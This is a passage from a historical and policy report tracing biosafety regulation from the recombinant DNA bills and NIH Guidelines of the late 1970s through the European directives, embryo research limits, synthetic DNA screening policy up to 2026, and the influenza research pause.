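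On 1 April Kennedy introduced S. 1217 for President Jimmy Carter's administration. The bill would have allowed people to make or possess recombinant DNA only in a licensed laboratory, as part of a registered project and in compliance with federal standards. The Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW), NIH's parent department, would adopt the NIH Guidelines as interim standards within 90 days, with any changes he thought necessary. Inspectors could enter laboratories and take samples, and a laboratory that refused an inspection could lose its licence. In *Information Item No. 51*, the department's patent lawyer, Latker, told universities that the bill set a precedent by requiring researchers to register projects before starting them, even when no federal money was involved.

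Kennedy had doubts about the administration's bill when he introduced it, and he soon rewrote it. His version gave the power to set standards and license laboratories to an independent commission of eleven members appointed by the President. Six had to be people who had never worked in biological research. His committee argued that HEW should not regulate the research because NIH, one of its agencies, paid for much of it. According to Fields in *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill*, the committee expected the commission to need about 50 inspectors.

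Representative Paul Rogers's bill, H.R. 7897, left regulation with HEW and let local biohazards committees do the inspections. It also addressed industry's fear of losing trade secrets. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Recombinant DNA Act* (1977) treats a research hypothesis or design as confidential, and an official who deliberately leaked one could have gone to prison for a year. Sullivan, in *Legislating the Laboratories*, reported maximum fines for the House and Senate bills of $10,000 a day in one and $50,000 in the other.

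By the end of 1977 all these bills had stalled. In early 1978 Rogers and Harley Staggers, who chaired the House commerce committee, tried a simpler one, H.R. 11192, which would have lasted only two years. *The Recombinant DNA Act*, a memorandum by Burke Zimmerman of the House staff, describes its terms. The bill would have applied two parts of the Guidelines to everybody, the containment levels and the lists of experiments that required each level. It left out the part on the duties of scientists, universities and NIH, because those clauses depended on the grant application process. HEW would have written administrative rules to replace them. HEW could have suspended a violator's HEW grants, imposed a civil penalty of $5,000 or asked a court to stop the work. Fredrickson endorsed the bill as "the most promising solution yet proposed" for setting national standards.

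| Bill | Regulator | When a state or city could have stricter rules | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 1217, April 1977 | HEW | After obtaining an exemption from HEW | Kennedy rewrote it |
| S. 1217, July 1977 | Independent commission | No strong federal pre-emption | Committee report |
| H.R. 7897, June 1977 | HEW | Only if needed to protect health or the environment | Subcommittee approval |
| H.R. 11192, February 1978 | HEW, for two years | Only if needed to protect health or the environment | Full committee approval |

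Staggers's committee, the House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce, approved H.R. 11192 in March 1978 and published its report, *Recombinant DNA act* (1978), with dissenting views. A second committee held a hearing in April. In June, Chira reported that the full House was expected to consider the bill soon, but it never passed.

### Scientists and universities lobby Congress

Many scientists began 1977 in favour of a federal law. After what had happened in Cambridge, Fields writes, they urged Congress to set uniform national rules so that towns would not each write their own. They turned against Kennedy's bill when they saw what was in it. Harlyn Halvorson, a biologist at Brandeis University, brought together more than two dozen scientific groups that objected to the cost of the commission, the powers it gave to non-biologists and the emphasis on hazards. In the summer of 1977,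 277 participants at two Gordon Conferences, the series where scientists had first raised the alarm in 1973, signed protests against the proposed legislation. Halvorson's coalition was still willing to accept some regulation, including most of Rogers's bill.

Harvard went further and lobbied for a bill. With two other universities it formed a group called Friends of DNA, which hired a lobbyist and sent a monthly newsletter to about 75 universities. Staggers asked a Harvard lobbyist to draft a bill, though congressional staff said that the draft contained procedural errors and Rogers replaced it. Harvard would support a bill only if it overrode state and local rules, and it withdrew its support when an amendment weakened the pre-emption clause in Rogers's original bill.

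Lobbying therefore explains much of why Kennedy's commission failed, but less of why the House bills did. Zimmerman, who had worked on the bills, blamed misunderstandings among the "most vocal" scientists and many amendments on small points of procedure. By his account, nobody in Congress had ever disputed that the NIH Guidelines should be the safety standards.

### New evidence of low risk

Scientists also had new evidence that the research was less dangerous than they had feared. In June 1977 about 50 researchers met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to review what was known about *E. coli* K-12, the usual laboratory strain. Tests described at the meeting, in which human volunteers had taken the bacteria, suggested that K-12 could not establish itself outside the laboratory. Sherwood Gorbach of Tufts reported to Fredrickson that the participants had agreed unanimously that inserting DNA could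 not turn K-12 into an epidemic pathogen.

This finding was important, but it did not cover other bacteria or rule out harm to an individual worker. It also did not stop the bills straight away. Kennedy's committee filed its report on 22 July, a week after Gorbach wrote to Fredrickson, and the House committee approved its bill eight months later. Falmouth probably did more to weaken the sense of urgency than to stop the bills directly. Fredrickson says legislators' enthusiasm "cooled progressively" over 1977 and 1978.

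Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of NIH planned a direct test of the danger, using polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice. In a P4 laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, they and their colleagues put the virus's DNA into weakened *E. coli* K-12, gave the living bacteria to mice by mouth or injection, and looked for antibodies that would show an infection. The bacteria did not infect the mice. Some preparations of the viral DNA did cause infections when injected without the bacteria. The group published these results in 1979, too late to explain why the bills of 1977 and 1978 had stalled.

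A lawsuit was one reason for caution about the polyoma study. NIH had issued the Guidelines before finishing the environmental impact statement required by the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969. It published a draft of the statement in September 1976 and the final version in October 1977. In May 1977, opponents filed two suits against NIH in different federal courts. In one, Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, asked for an order stopping all recombinant DNA research. The other, *Mack v. Califano*, sought to block the polyoma study.

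In March 1978 the court in *Mack* refused to stop the study. The government had relied on the final impact statement in its defence, and the court found that NIH had "taken a hard look" at the consequences of recombinant DNA experiments. The case was about whether NIH had considered the risks properly, so even if the plaintiff had won, the Guidelines would not have extended to private companies.

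### Pre-emption and the search for other powers

The disagreement over local rules was harder to settle. Under the House bills, a city that wanted stricter rules had to show they were necessary to protect health or the environment. Zimmerman explains that H.R. 11192 strengthened researchers' protection against local rules by keeping a broad definition of recombinant DNA and leaving it to the Guidelines to exempt harmless experiments. If the bill itself had excluded those experiments, federal law would not have covered them, and cities would have been free to regulate them.

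Universities argued that overlapping local and federal rules would create red tape and force scientists to choose employers based on local law. In April 1977 a geneticist at Stanford University Medical Center (1977) warned Kennedy that without federal pre-emption every town would reopen the debate about what was safe. Environmental groups wanted towns to keep the right to set their own rules, and so did Kennedy, whose state included Cambridge. The White House sympathized with them. Joseph Onek, a domestic policy adviser to Carter, said that Cambridge seemed to have found a "liveable compromise" and that he would hate to override it.

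The vote in Staggers's committee was acrimonious. According to Chira, in *House Committee Passes Recombinant DNA Bill*, Staggers took a voice vote on pre-emption, and opponents accused him of ignoring a member who asked for a recorded one. The Senate bill of March 1978 had no pre-emption clause. Congressional aides told Chira that the Senate would probably not pass the bill without one, but Kennedy strongly opposed adding it. The dispute over pre-emption is the explanation for the failure that best fits the events of 1978. By then the House had abandoned the idea of a commission, NIH's director supported the bill, and almost everyone accepted the Guidelines as the standard, but the sponsors in the two chambers still disagreed about whether a city could set stricter rules.

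Kennedy also had an alternative to legislation. Section 361 of the Public Health Service Act lets the federal government make regulations to stop communicable diseases from spreading. The Environmental Defense Fund had suggested in 1976 that HEW use it to impose the Guidelines on everybody. In May 1978 Kennedy and Senator Adlai Stevenson asked HEW Secretary Joseph Califano to consider this. The department replied that its lawyers thought Califano might exceed his authority, and that it preferred a new law. Some officials also feared that using a disease-control power against a hazard nobody had demonstrated would make it easier to regulate many other activities the same way.

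In December 1978, when HEW released a revised and looser version of the Guidelines, Califano asked agencies including the Food and Drug Administration and the Environmental Protection Agency to use their existing powers to extend the Guidelines to private research. Fredrickson thought this was a helpful alternative to legislation. The earlier bills had already failed, but the request gave Congress less reason to revive them.

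Stevenson still planned to introduce another bill in 1979. When another senator asked for his opinion, Berg (1979) replied that he was "unalterably and unequivocally opposed to legislation, whether federal, state or local".

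## Looser guidelines in America and binding law in Europe, from 1979

In December 1978 NIH issued the first general revision of its Guidelines, which took effect in January 1979. The revision moved most experiments to lower levels of containment and exempted some. One exemption, still listed in the University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2026), covers DNA from species that already exchange genes in nature, so joining their genes in a laboratory is unlikely to produce anything new.

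The revision was stricter in one respect. From 1979, a university that received NIH support for any recombinant DNA research had to apply the Guidelines to all such research it conducted, so its professors could no longer avoid them by taking company money.

NIH also brought more outsiders into the decisions. The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC), which had drafted the original rules, began with 14 members, all scientists. It added a professor of government and a bioethicist in 1976. The revision expanded it to 25 voting members, at least six of whom had to know about subjects such as law, public attitudes, the environment or public health. Each university's biosafety committee also needed two members from outside the university to represent the surrounding community.

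Talbot thinks the most important change may have been a procedure for making further changes. Anyone could propose a change. NIH published the proposal at least 30 days before a RAC meeting, the committee discussed it in public and voted, and the NIH director decided. NIH could have used this procedure to tighten the rules, but over the next few years it mainly loosened them, about once every three months.

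### The relaxations of 1980 and 1981

Most of the loosening concerned *E. coli* K-12, which experts had judged harmless in 1977. About 80% of recombinant DNA studies used it, according to *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for Congress (Johnson, 1982). In January 1980 NIH lowered the physical containment it required for some of these studies. Many of the scientists involved could now notify their local committee instead of sending NIH the details. In November NIH lowered containment again and cut more of the paperwork.

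By April 1981 scientists could do an estimated 80 to 85% of experiments at the lowest containment levels, and 97% needed no approval from NIH, according to *Impacts of Applied Genetics*, a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. Three months later, after representatives of the local committees wrote to ask for relief, NIH exempted research with K-12 and a few other hosts. If K-12 was still as popular as before, this change freed up to four-fifths of American experiments from the Guidelines. The true share was somewhat smaller, because the exemption excluded the most dangerous DNA.

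### The proposal to make the Guidelines voluntary

In April 1981 RAC discussed a plan by two biologists, Allan Campbell and David Baltimore, to turn what was left of the guidelines into a voluntary code of laboratory practice. Baltimore had helped organise Asilomar. The plan would lower containment for most experiments and abolish every penalty for breaking the rules, but keep the list of prohibited experiments.

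RAC asked a working group under Susan Gottesman, an NIH biologist, to study the idea. The group wanted the Guidelines to stay compulsory. Baltimore then offered a compromise, which RAC rewrote and published for comment in December. This version was voluntary too and replaced the prohibitions with warnings against cloning toxin genes or giving organisms new resistance to drugs. Gottesman published a rival version three days later. It kept the Guidelines mandatory for institutions with NIH funding and required NIH or a local committee to approve some experiments in advance.

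Paul Berg supported the voluntary plan. He now thought the dangers remote or perhaps non-existent, and believed that the Guidelines had been most useful for teaching scientists to think about safety. Yet he advised against stressing the word "voluntary", because many scientists would take it as permission to ignore the advice. In February 1982 RAC chose Gottesman's version by 17 votes to 3, and NIH adopted it in April.

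By then compulsory rules were only a small burden on most scientists. NIH had spent about $500,000 administering them in 1980 and employed six people full-time to do so. The Office of Technology Assessment had warned that states and cities might start regulating again if NIH abolished the Guidelines. Researchers who remembered Cambridge therefore had a good reason to keep a federal rule, even one they thought scientifically unnecessary. This probably helps explain the lopsided vote, though some members may have wanted to keep checks on the few experiments that still worried them.

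The new version allowed experiments that NIH had banned in 1976, including the deliberate release of altered organisms, if NIH and the local committee approved them.

### Private companies and the Guidelines

Companies without federal money were still free to ignore the Guidelines. In January 1980 Senator Stevenson introduced a bill that would have required them to report their genetic engineering to the government, but Congress did not act on it. The same month NIH added a section to the Guidelines called "Voluntary Compliance". A company could register its experiments and its biosafety committee with NIH, ask what a rule meant, and have new hosts and vectors certified. NIH promised to protect the company's trade secrets. Talbot reports that 51 companies had registered their committees by 1983.

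Firms used the system even when it could delay them. The Guidelines required NIH's approval for certain experiments with more than 10 litres of culture, a limit that came from Asilomar. Manufacturers who wanted to make human insulin, growth hormone or interferon in large tanks submitted their plans to NIH, although no law required it. RAC reviewed the plans and recommended approval. A company that went through this review could tell its neighbours, its insurers and, if necessary, a court that it had met the accepted national standard.

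Volunteering for review could also expose a company to public scrutiny that it could legally have avoided. Budiansky (1984) reports in *Watch on human experiments* that a company called AGS asked RAC to review a field test of bacteria that protect plants from frost. RAC planned to discuss the proposal in private to protect commercial secrets. Jeremy Rifkin, an activist against genetic engineering, went to court, and the judges ordered the committee to wait until it had given proper public notice and explained why it needed a closed session.

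### The Coordinated Framework of 1986

Field tests and commercial products raised questions that a medical research agency could not easily handle. In 1984 a federal judge blocked a similar frost test by the University of California because NIH had not adequately studied its environmental effects. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was already planning to regulate such releases under a chemicals law, the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976.

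In June 1986 the White House science office published the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology. It divided oversight among agencies according to each product's intended use, on the view that genetic engineering did not need its own law.

| Agency | Main responsibility | Source of its power |
|---|---|---|
| Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Medicines and food | Food, drug and public health laws |
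| Department of Agriculture | Crops, plant pests and animal vaccines | Plant pest laws and a 1913 law on animal vaccines |
| EPA | Pesticides and microbes for industrial use | Pesticide law and the Toxic Substances Control Act |
| Occupational Safety and Health Administration | Workers' safety | Workplace safety law of 1970 |
| NIH | Research at institutions it funds | Conditions on grants |

The framework gave agencies no new powers. *Regulating Science* (Fogleman 1987) notes that the science office cited no legal authority when it proposed the framework in 1984. Its force came from older statutes, and agencies still had to work out how those applied to living things. The EPA did not finish its rules for industrial microbes until 1997. But a company that wanted to sell a genetically engineered drug or pesticide now had to satisfy an agency that could keep the product off the market. The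 framework did not extend NIH's containment rules to the company's research laboratory.

### From NIH to the FDA for gene therapy

The rules for human gene transfer, the deliberate introduction of altered genetic material into people, also began as a funding condition and became a statute. In 1984, RAC decided to review every proposal. The first gene therapy experiment, which NIH approved in 1990, had to pass a special subcommittee, then the full RAC, then the NIH director.

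As trials became more common, NIH shortened this process almost every year. From 1995, the FDA alone approved trials that involved no new disease or method of delivering genes. In July 1996, NIH proposed to abolish RAC and leave all approvals to the FDA, which had legal authority over experimental drugs, whoever paid for them. Of the 61 public comments on abolishing the committee, NIH counted 41 against. Many objectors valued RAC as a place to debate the ethics of gene therapy in public, and pointed out that the FDA did not routinely consider ethics.

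NIH kept RAC but reduced it from 25 members to 15. The committee would still discuss novel experiments in public but could no longer approve or reject them. NIH gave up its own power of approval in 1997. It had worried that people mistook its approval on safety grounds for an endorsement of the science, even though some trials were poorly designed.

NIH argued in *Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Research* (2018) that researchers were sending the same documents to two agencies and that very few trials still merited special discussion. NIH (2019) then ended RAC's public review of individual trials and the requirement to register them with NIH and report on them. It renamed the committee and gave it the broader task of advising on new biotechnologies. Local biosafety committees still had to approve each trial. The federal safety check thus became stronger in law, because the FDA could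 stop a privately funded trial, but public debate about ethics no longer had a formal place in the process.

### NIH's plan to replace the Guidelines

NIH began preparing a much larger change in 2025. Starting that June, institutions had to publish the minutes of their biosafety committees, according to the University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025). In September NIH (2025) announced a general reform of biosafety, and on 19 August 2026 it published a draft policy that would replace the Guidelines.

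The existing rules apply to a harmless bacterium with an added gene but not to a natural strain that causes disease. The draft policy in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would cover both, as well as toxins and prions (misfolded proteins that can cause brain disease), if the work might endanger human health. It would not cover genetically modified plants. An institution could not begin work under the policy until NIH approved its written assurance that it would comply, which it would have to renew at least every four years.

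The draft's rules for less dangerous work are more relaxed. A comparison by NIH (2026) shows that a single member of the local committee could approve some experiments that now need the whole committee's approval. The committee could also lower containment for moderately dangerous organisms, which now requires NIH's consent. In return, institutions would have to publish reports of all but trivial accidents on their websites and tell NIH about the serious ones within about a day.

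Enforcement would still depend on grants. A university that takes any NIH money would have to apply the policy to all its biomedical research with biohazards, and could lose funding if it did not. The draft only encourages everyone else to follow its principles, and NIH asked the public how to persuade them. Fredrickson had faced the same problem with drug companies in 1976.

Comments closed on 19 October 2026. NIH (2026) had planned to publish the final policy that autumn but apparently had not done so by early December. The policy would take effect six months after publication, and the Guidelines remain in force until then. They could remain in force even longer in Cambridge, Massachusetts, because the city's ordinance preserves their last version.

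### Britain's advisory group and its regulations

British scientists had the same fears as the Americans, and Britain had a binding rule within three and a half years of Asilomar. In 1976 the government set up the Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group (GMAG), which included scientists, trade unionists, employers and representatives of the public, to advise laboratories on the containment they needed. Laboratories consulted it voluntarily at first, but the Health and Safety (Genetic Manipulation) Regulations 1978 made it an offence to start genetic manipulation work without notifying both GMAG and the Health and Safety Executive, which inspects workplaces.

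The regulations did not turn GMAG's advice into law. But the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 already required employers to protect their staff and the public as far as was reasonably practicable, and inspectors could order dangerous work to stop. A laboratory that ignored that advice therefore took a serious legal risk.

Britain also relaxed its precautions as the evidence improved. GMAG adopted a scheme by Sydney Brenner, who had argued for weakened organisms at Asilomar. The scheme rated experiments by how likely the foreign DNA was to reach human cells, whether it would make an active protein there, and how much damage that protein could do. Many experiments moved to lower containment as a result. But notification remained a legal duty, so the government could ease the technical advice without making the whole system voluntary.

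### The European directives of 1990

The European Community, the forerunner of the EU, took longer to adopt binding law. In 1978 the Commission proposed a directive, a law that member states must carry out through their own legislation. It withdrew the proposal as fears faded, and in 1982 the member governments agreed only to recommend that laboratories register their work. At that point Europe as a whole had weaker rules than the United States.

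By the end of the decade companies wanted to build factories and test altered organisms outdoors, and countries were making their own laws. Denmark passed a gene technology act in 1986. In 1989 a German court stopped the chemical company Hoechst from operating a plant that would make insulin with genetically engineered bacteria, because no statute authorised the technology. Hoechst, like Biogen in Cambridge, needed a law to build, and the German parliament passed one the following year.

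The Community adopted two directives in April 1990. Directive 90/219 covered work with genetically modified microbes in laboratories and factories. Users had to assess the risks, notify a national authority before using premises for the first time, prepare for emergencies where necessary and report accidents. Directive 90/220 prohibited the release of any genetically modified organism without official consent. Both applied to private companies as well as universities, and each country had to enforce them. Britain replaced its own regulations to comply.

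The laboratory directive also settled the question that had divided the US Congress, whether local rules could be stricter. The Community passed it under its treaty's environmental powers, which let member states keep stricter rules. The release directive gave countries much less freedom over products, because different national rules would have obstructed trade.

European and American rules differed more because of governments' legal powers and who wanted a law than because of the evidence of danger. Both sides were looking at largely the same experiments, and by 1990 most scientists thought the original fears exaggerated. British ministers could use a general safety statute, while HEW's lawyers doubted that the American law on communicable diseases went far enough. European companies needed permission to build and a common market to sell in. In the United States, NIH grants already covered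 most universities and many companies followed the Guidelines anyway, so fewer people pressed for a statute.

### What became of the Asilomar clauses

The table compares the 1975 clauses with the American rules in force in late 2026 and with the EU's laboratory law. The EU revised that law in 1998 and reissued it in 2009 as Directive 2009/41.

| Clause of 1975 | NIH Guidelines | EU law |
|---|---|---|
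| Containment matched to estimated risk | Kept, with four levels, but most K-12 work is exempt | Strengthened: four risk classes with legal minimum precautions |
| Weakened hosts and vectors for riskier work | Softened: most work no longer needs them | Softened: one factor in assessing risk |
| No DNA from highly pathogenic organisms | Softened: possible with approval | Softened: the riskiest work needs official consent |
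| No cloning of toxin genes | Softened: NIH must approve work on the most potent toxins | Softened: precautions depend on the risk |
| No harmful cultures above 10 litres | Softened: possible with approval | Dropped as a separate limit |
| Training and warnings for staff | Kept | Kept |
| Periodic health checks | Softened: the institution decides when staff need them | Kept for dangerous organisms, in a separate law on workers' safety |
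| No eating, drinking or smoking; no pipetting by mouth | Kept | Kept |
| Free sharing of safer hosts and vectors | Little needed now that ordinary K-12 is acceptable | Dropped |
| Regular reassessment | Softened: NIH has no fixed timetable | Kept: users must review their own assessments |
| Research on the risks | NIH began a programme in 1979; the 2026 draft proposes a centre to study accidents | Dropped |

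The rule on antibiotic resistance had already changed direction twice by 1976, and it has since become less strict. Today a scientist needs the NIH director's personal approval to give a microbe a resistance it does not acquire naturally, if this could make a disease harder to control. NIH kept that requirement when it removed RAC from the process. The 2026 draft does not list such experiments among the research that needs NIH's approval.

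In 1976 the Guidelines required a P4 laboratory for cloning random fragments of monkey DNA in *E. coli* K-12. The experiment is now normally exempt from them in the United States. In an EU country it normally falls into the lowest risk class, but the biologist must still write a risk assessment, keep it for inspectors and work in a laboratory that the authorities know about.

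## Later codes in biology: embryos, DNA synthesis and dangerous pathogens

In 1990, the year of the European gene technology directives, the British Parliament turned a voluntary limit on embryo research into criminal law. The limit was a response to in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors combine eggs and sperm outside the body. In 1982, four years after the first IVF birth, the government asked a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock what the law should let doctors and scientists do with the resulting embryos.

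### Embryo research and heritable gene editing

Warnock's committee recommended in 1984 a 14-day limit on growing human embryos in the laboratory. The primitive streak, a line of cells that marks where the body will form, appears at about 14 days. Warnock wanted a number as well as a biological sign because "everyone can count up to 14, and everyone can keep and examine records" (quoted in BioEdge, *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research*, 2026).

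Parliament took six years to pass a law. In the meantime, the Medical Research Council, which funds British medical science, and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a Voluntary Licensing Authority. From 1985 it inspected IVF clinics and approved research that respected the 14-day limit, but it had no legal power over anyone who ignored it. Many scientists wanted a statute because the alternative might have been a ban. In February 1985 a bill to outlaw embryo research won a vote in the House of Commons by 238 to 66 but failed only because its supporters ran out of parliamentary time.

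The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 kept the limit and made it a crime to exceed it. Research must stop at 14 days or when the primitive streak appears, whichever comes first, and a scientist who continues can be imprisoned for up to ten years. The Act also created a regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), to license every project. No accident had prompted the law. It gave researchers clear permission to study embryos for up to two weeks, which mattered a good deal to them because they had recently faced a ban.

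The limit also hardly restricted them, since no laboratory could then keep an embryo alive that long. In 2016 two teams grew embryos for 12 or 13 days and stopped because of the rule. Pressure to relax it has increased since.

BBC Science Focus' *Public supports 14-day embryo research limit extension* lists the United States, Japan and China among the many countries where the 14-day rule governs research, but the rule's legal force varies. It is a statute in the Netherlands but only a guideline from scientific bodies in the United States. NIH cannot enforce it through grants, as it does the NIH Guidelines, because since 1996 Congress has barred federal funding for research that destroys embryos. The International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many institutions follow, relaxed the rule in May 2021. As Genetic Literacy Project's *International guidance limiting human embryo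 research to 14 days has been relaxed* (2021) explains, the society suggested that reviewers consider longer experiments case by case, without setting a new limit.

The British limit has not changed, although the HFEA has recommended extending it. BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days* reports that the HFEA's chief executive announced the proposal at a conference in 2024. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, which advises on ethical questions in medicine, was still setting out the case for reform in a briefing for a debate in June 2026. The stem cell society could relax its rule by publishing new guidelines, whereas Britain needs an Act of Parliament to change its limit.

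Gene editing raised a different question about embryos, because a child born from an edited embryo can pass the change on to later generations. By 2015 a tool called CRISPR had made it much easier to change DNA at a chosen point. In March of that year a group that included Paul Berg and David Baltimore, two of the organisers of Asilomar, published an article in *Science* urging scientists to discourage any attempt to make a child from an edited embryo. In December an international summit in Washington, chaired by Baltimore, agreed on a fuller statement, which said that laboratory research could continue but that clinical use would be irresponsible until researchers had resolved the safety problems and society broadly agreed on the purpose.

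Fifteen days later President Obama signed a spending law with a rider, an extra clause on a separate subject. The rider prohibited the FDA from considering any application to treat patients with embryos whose heritable DNA had been deliberately altered. Congress placed this funding condition on the regulator, whereas NIH places its conditions on the scientists it funds. Because a clinical trial of this kind needs the FDA's permission, the rider also blocks companies that take no federal money.

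The summit's "until" thus became a flat prohibition, though one that lasts only as long as the spending law that contains it. Congress renewed it the next year and repeatedly afterwards. Spivak and colleagues object that the rider cut short a national discussion that the summit had only begun. The rider also undermined the FDA's work on methods of preventing mitochondrial diseases, which mothers can pass on through DNA outside the cell nucleus. Spivak and colleagues attribute the rider to the new editing tools and their first use on human embryos, so Congress was reacting to news of a technique rather than to an injury.

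China made it a crime to implant an edited human embryo after children had been born from such embryos. In November 2018 the biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited. Chinese rules from 2003 already forbade this, but they carried no criminal penalty of their own, and a court sentenced He to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. The new offence, in force since March 2021, carries a sentence of up to seven years.

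### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

DNA synthesis companies make DNA chemically from a sequence that a customer sends them, usually online. In June 2006 a reporter for the *Guardian* ordered a short piece of smallpox virus DNA and had it sent to a house in London. Scientists had helped him choose a piece that was as safe as possible. The story embarrassed the industry, because only some firms checked their orders.

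The firms also organised because of a 2004 law in which Congress made it a serious crime to produce the smallpox virus without permission. The law defined the virus so broadly that companies feared filling an innocent order could be a crime. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, write that the industry worked on its own rules partly so that any government requirements would be sensible. The companies expected some law and wanted to influence it, not only to forestall it.

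DNA synthesis companies first had to agree among themselves on how to screen orders. By 2009 a group of German firms had drafted a code under which human experts would check doubtful orders. Two of the largest manufacturers proposed a cheaper, fully automatic check, then withdrew it after critics said it was less effective than what many firms already did. On 19 November 2009 the two manufacturers and three other companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and announced a protocol very similar to the German code. The new protocol's main clause committed members to screen every order and every customer. Eight days later the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published its own draft guidance.

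The final guidance of October 2010 was voluntary, even for scientists with federal grants. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, a study of policy on synthetic biology, judges it weaker and narrower than the companies' own protocols. HHS had refused requests to extend it beyond the pathogens and toxins that the law already controlled, because scientists could not yet reliably tell from a sequence alone whether it was dangerous.

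In December 2006 a federal advisory board on biosecurity had already recommended a stronger option: requiring federal grantees to buy only from companies that followed screening rules. Officials preferred voluntary guidance, which was easy to update and needed no new regulator. In 2015 the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genomics research centre, found that most companies were complying voluntarily, but it too saw federal purchasing as a strong incentive for the rest.

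Concern about AI finally led the government to use that incentive. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 told agencies to make screening a condition of research grants, on the view that synthetic DNA could turn a dangerous design into a physical organism. White House OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) set out the details. From 26 April 2025, grantees were to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers who declared that they followed the framework. According to an estimate in *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, a legal overview, roughly three-quarters of American customers for synthetic DNA receive federal funds. The new condition therefore put pressure on private companies through their customers, whereas NIH's funding condition of 1976 had not affected them.

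Nine days after the condition was due to take effect, President Trump signed an order on biological research that told officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. They missed the deadline by 15 months. The legal overview treats the old framework as still valid in the meantime, while Epstein and colleagues treat it as rescinded. Epstein and colleagues also heard from researchers who disagreed about whether earlier HHS recommendations, from 2023, still applied.

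On 5 November 2026 the White House issued the replacement. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* describes the main change as a move away from suppliers vouching for themselves. NIST, the federal standards agency, will test the companies or software that do the screening, and HHS will publish a list of suppliers that meet the requirements. A grantee who buys elsewhere can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for further funding for up to five years, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*. One researcher's violation can count against a whole university. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

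| Clause of the 2009 industry protocol | US guidance of 2010, voluntary | US policy of 2026, a funding condition |
|---|---|---|
| Check every order for dangerous sequences | Softened: fewer kinds of order need a closer look | Strengthened: only a screener that NIST has verified may do the check |
| Verify customers | Strengthened: adds a list of warning signs | Strengthened: verification becomes compulsory |
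| Keep records for eight years | Kept | Kept, although the 2023 guidance had asked for only three years |
| Refuse and report suspicious orders | Kept: unresolved concerns go to the FBI | Strengthened: screeners also report flagged orders directly to the authorities |

The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in a customer's own laboratory and were not part of the 2010 guidance. New synthesisers may run only jobs that a verified screener has authorised.

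Scientists interviewed about the policy mostly welcomed it but doubted its reach, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thinks some key terms are vague and regrets that the policy covers only federal grantees. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that it doesn't cover the many benchtop machines already in use. Drew Endy of Stanford worries that NIST has a lot to do quickly and may not get the money.

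Esvelt had earlier helped show how uneven voluntary screening was. In 2024 he and two colleagues placed disguised orders for DNA related to a regulated virus, and 36 of 38 companies were willing to supply it. The industry consortium called the test misleading because the companies knew the orders came from well-known MIT laboratories. That objection is fair for the customer check but less convincing for the sequence check, which is supposed to work whoever the customer is.

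Many of the companies now want a law. The White House acknowledges in its policy that firms that screen carefully have had to compete with firms that don't, and a funding condition does not bind a supplier that sells only to private customers. In January 2026, Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026), which would direct the Commerce Department to write binding rules for all suppliers. In June, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined American DNA manufacturers in an open letter asking for mandatory screening (Foundation for American Innovation, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026). By mid-November, Congress had passed neither the Senate bill nor a similar one in the House.

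States have also tried to regulate the sale of synthetic DNA. In 2021 Maryland considered fining uncertified suppliers up to $1,000 a day. A trade association argued for one federal rule instead of a "patchwork" of state laws, much as Harvard had in 1977, and the sponsors withdrew the bill. In 2022 California passed a milder law, which requires the California State University system to set purchasing rules for synthetic DNA and to consider using the industry consortium's criteria.

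In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require every company selling synthetic DNA in the EU to screen orders, with penalties of up to 5% of global annual revenue. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expect the EU to adopt the act in 2027. Britain's 2024 screening guidance is still voluntary.

Mehta and Hopkins attribute the American momentum to a combination of incidents, security fears in both parties and support from industry. They count three federal actions on screening between 2006 and 2018 and 18 since 2022. Most of these were reports, letters and bills, so the count is a better measure of attention than of legal force. The *Guardian* story, on its own, led only to advice. Binding conditions came only after AI had made the subject urgent, and a change of president then delayed them by a year and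 a half.

### The influenza pause and the rules that followed

In late 2011, two research groups, one in the Netherlands and one in the United States, were preparing to publish experiments that had made a bird flu virus able to spread between mammals. The federal biosecurity board asked the journals to leave out some details. In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers, including the leaders of both groups, announced in *Nature* and *Science* that they would pause such experiments for 60 days so that governments and scientists could discuss them.

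The pause lasted a year. When the researchers ended it in January 2013, they told colleagues not to restart work in the United States, or with US funding elsewhere, until the US government had decided on its conditions. HHS published criteria for funding this kind of bird flu research the following month.

The influenza pause began much like the one in 1974, with scientists stopping their own work and asking for time. The biologists at Asilomar used that time to write detailed rules, which NIH could adopt within a day of the conference. But the influenza researchers' statement mainly promised a temporary stop, and officials wrote almost everything that followed.

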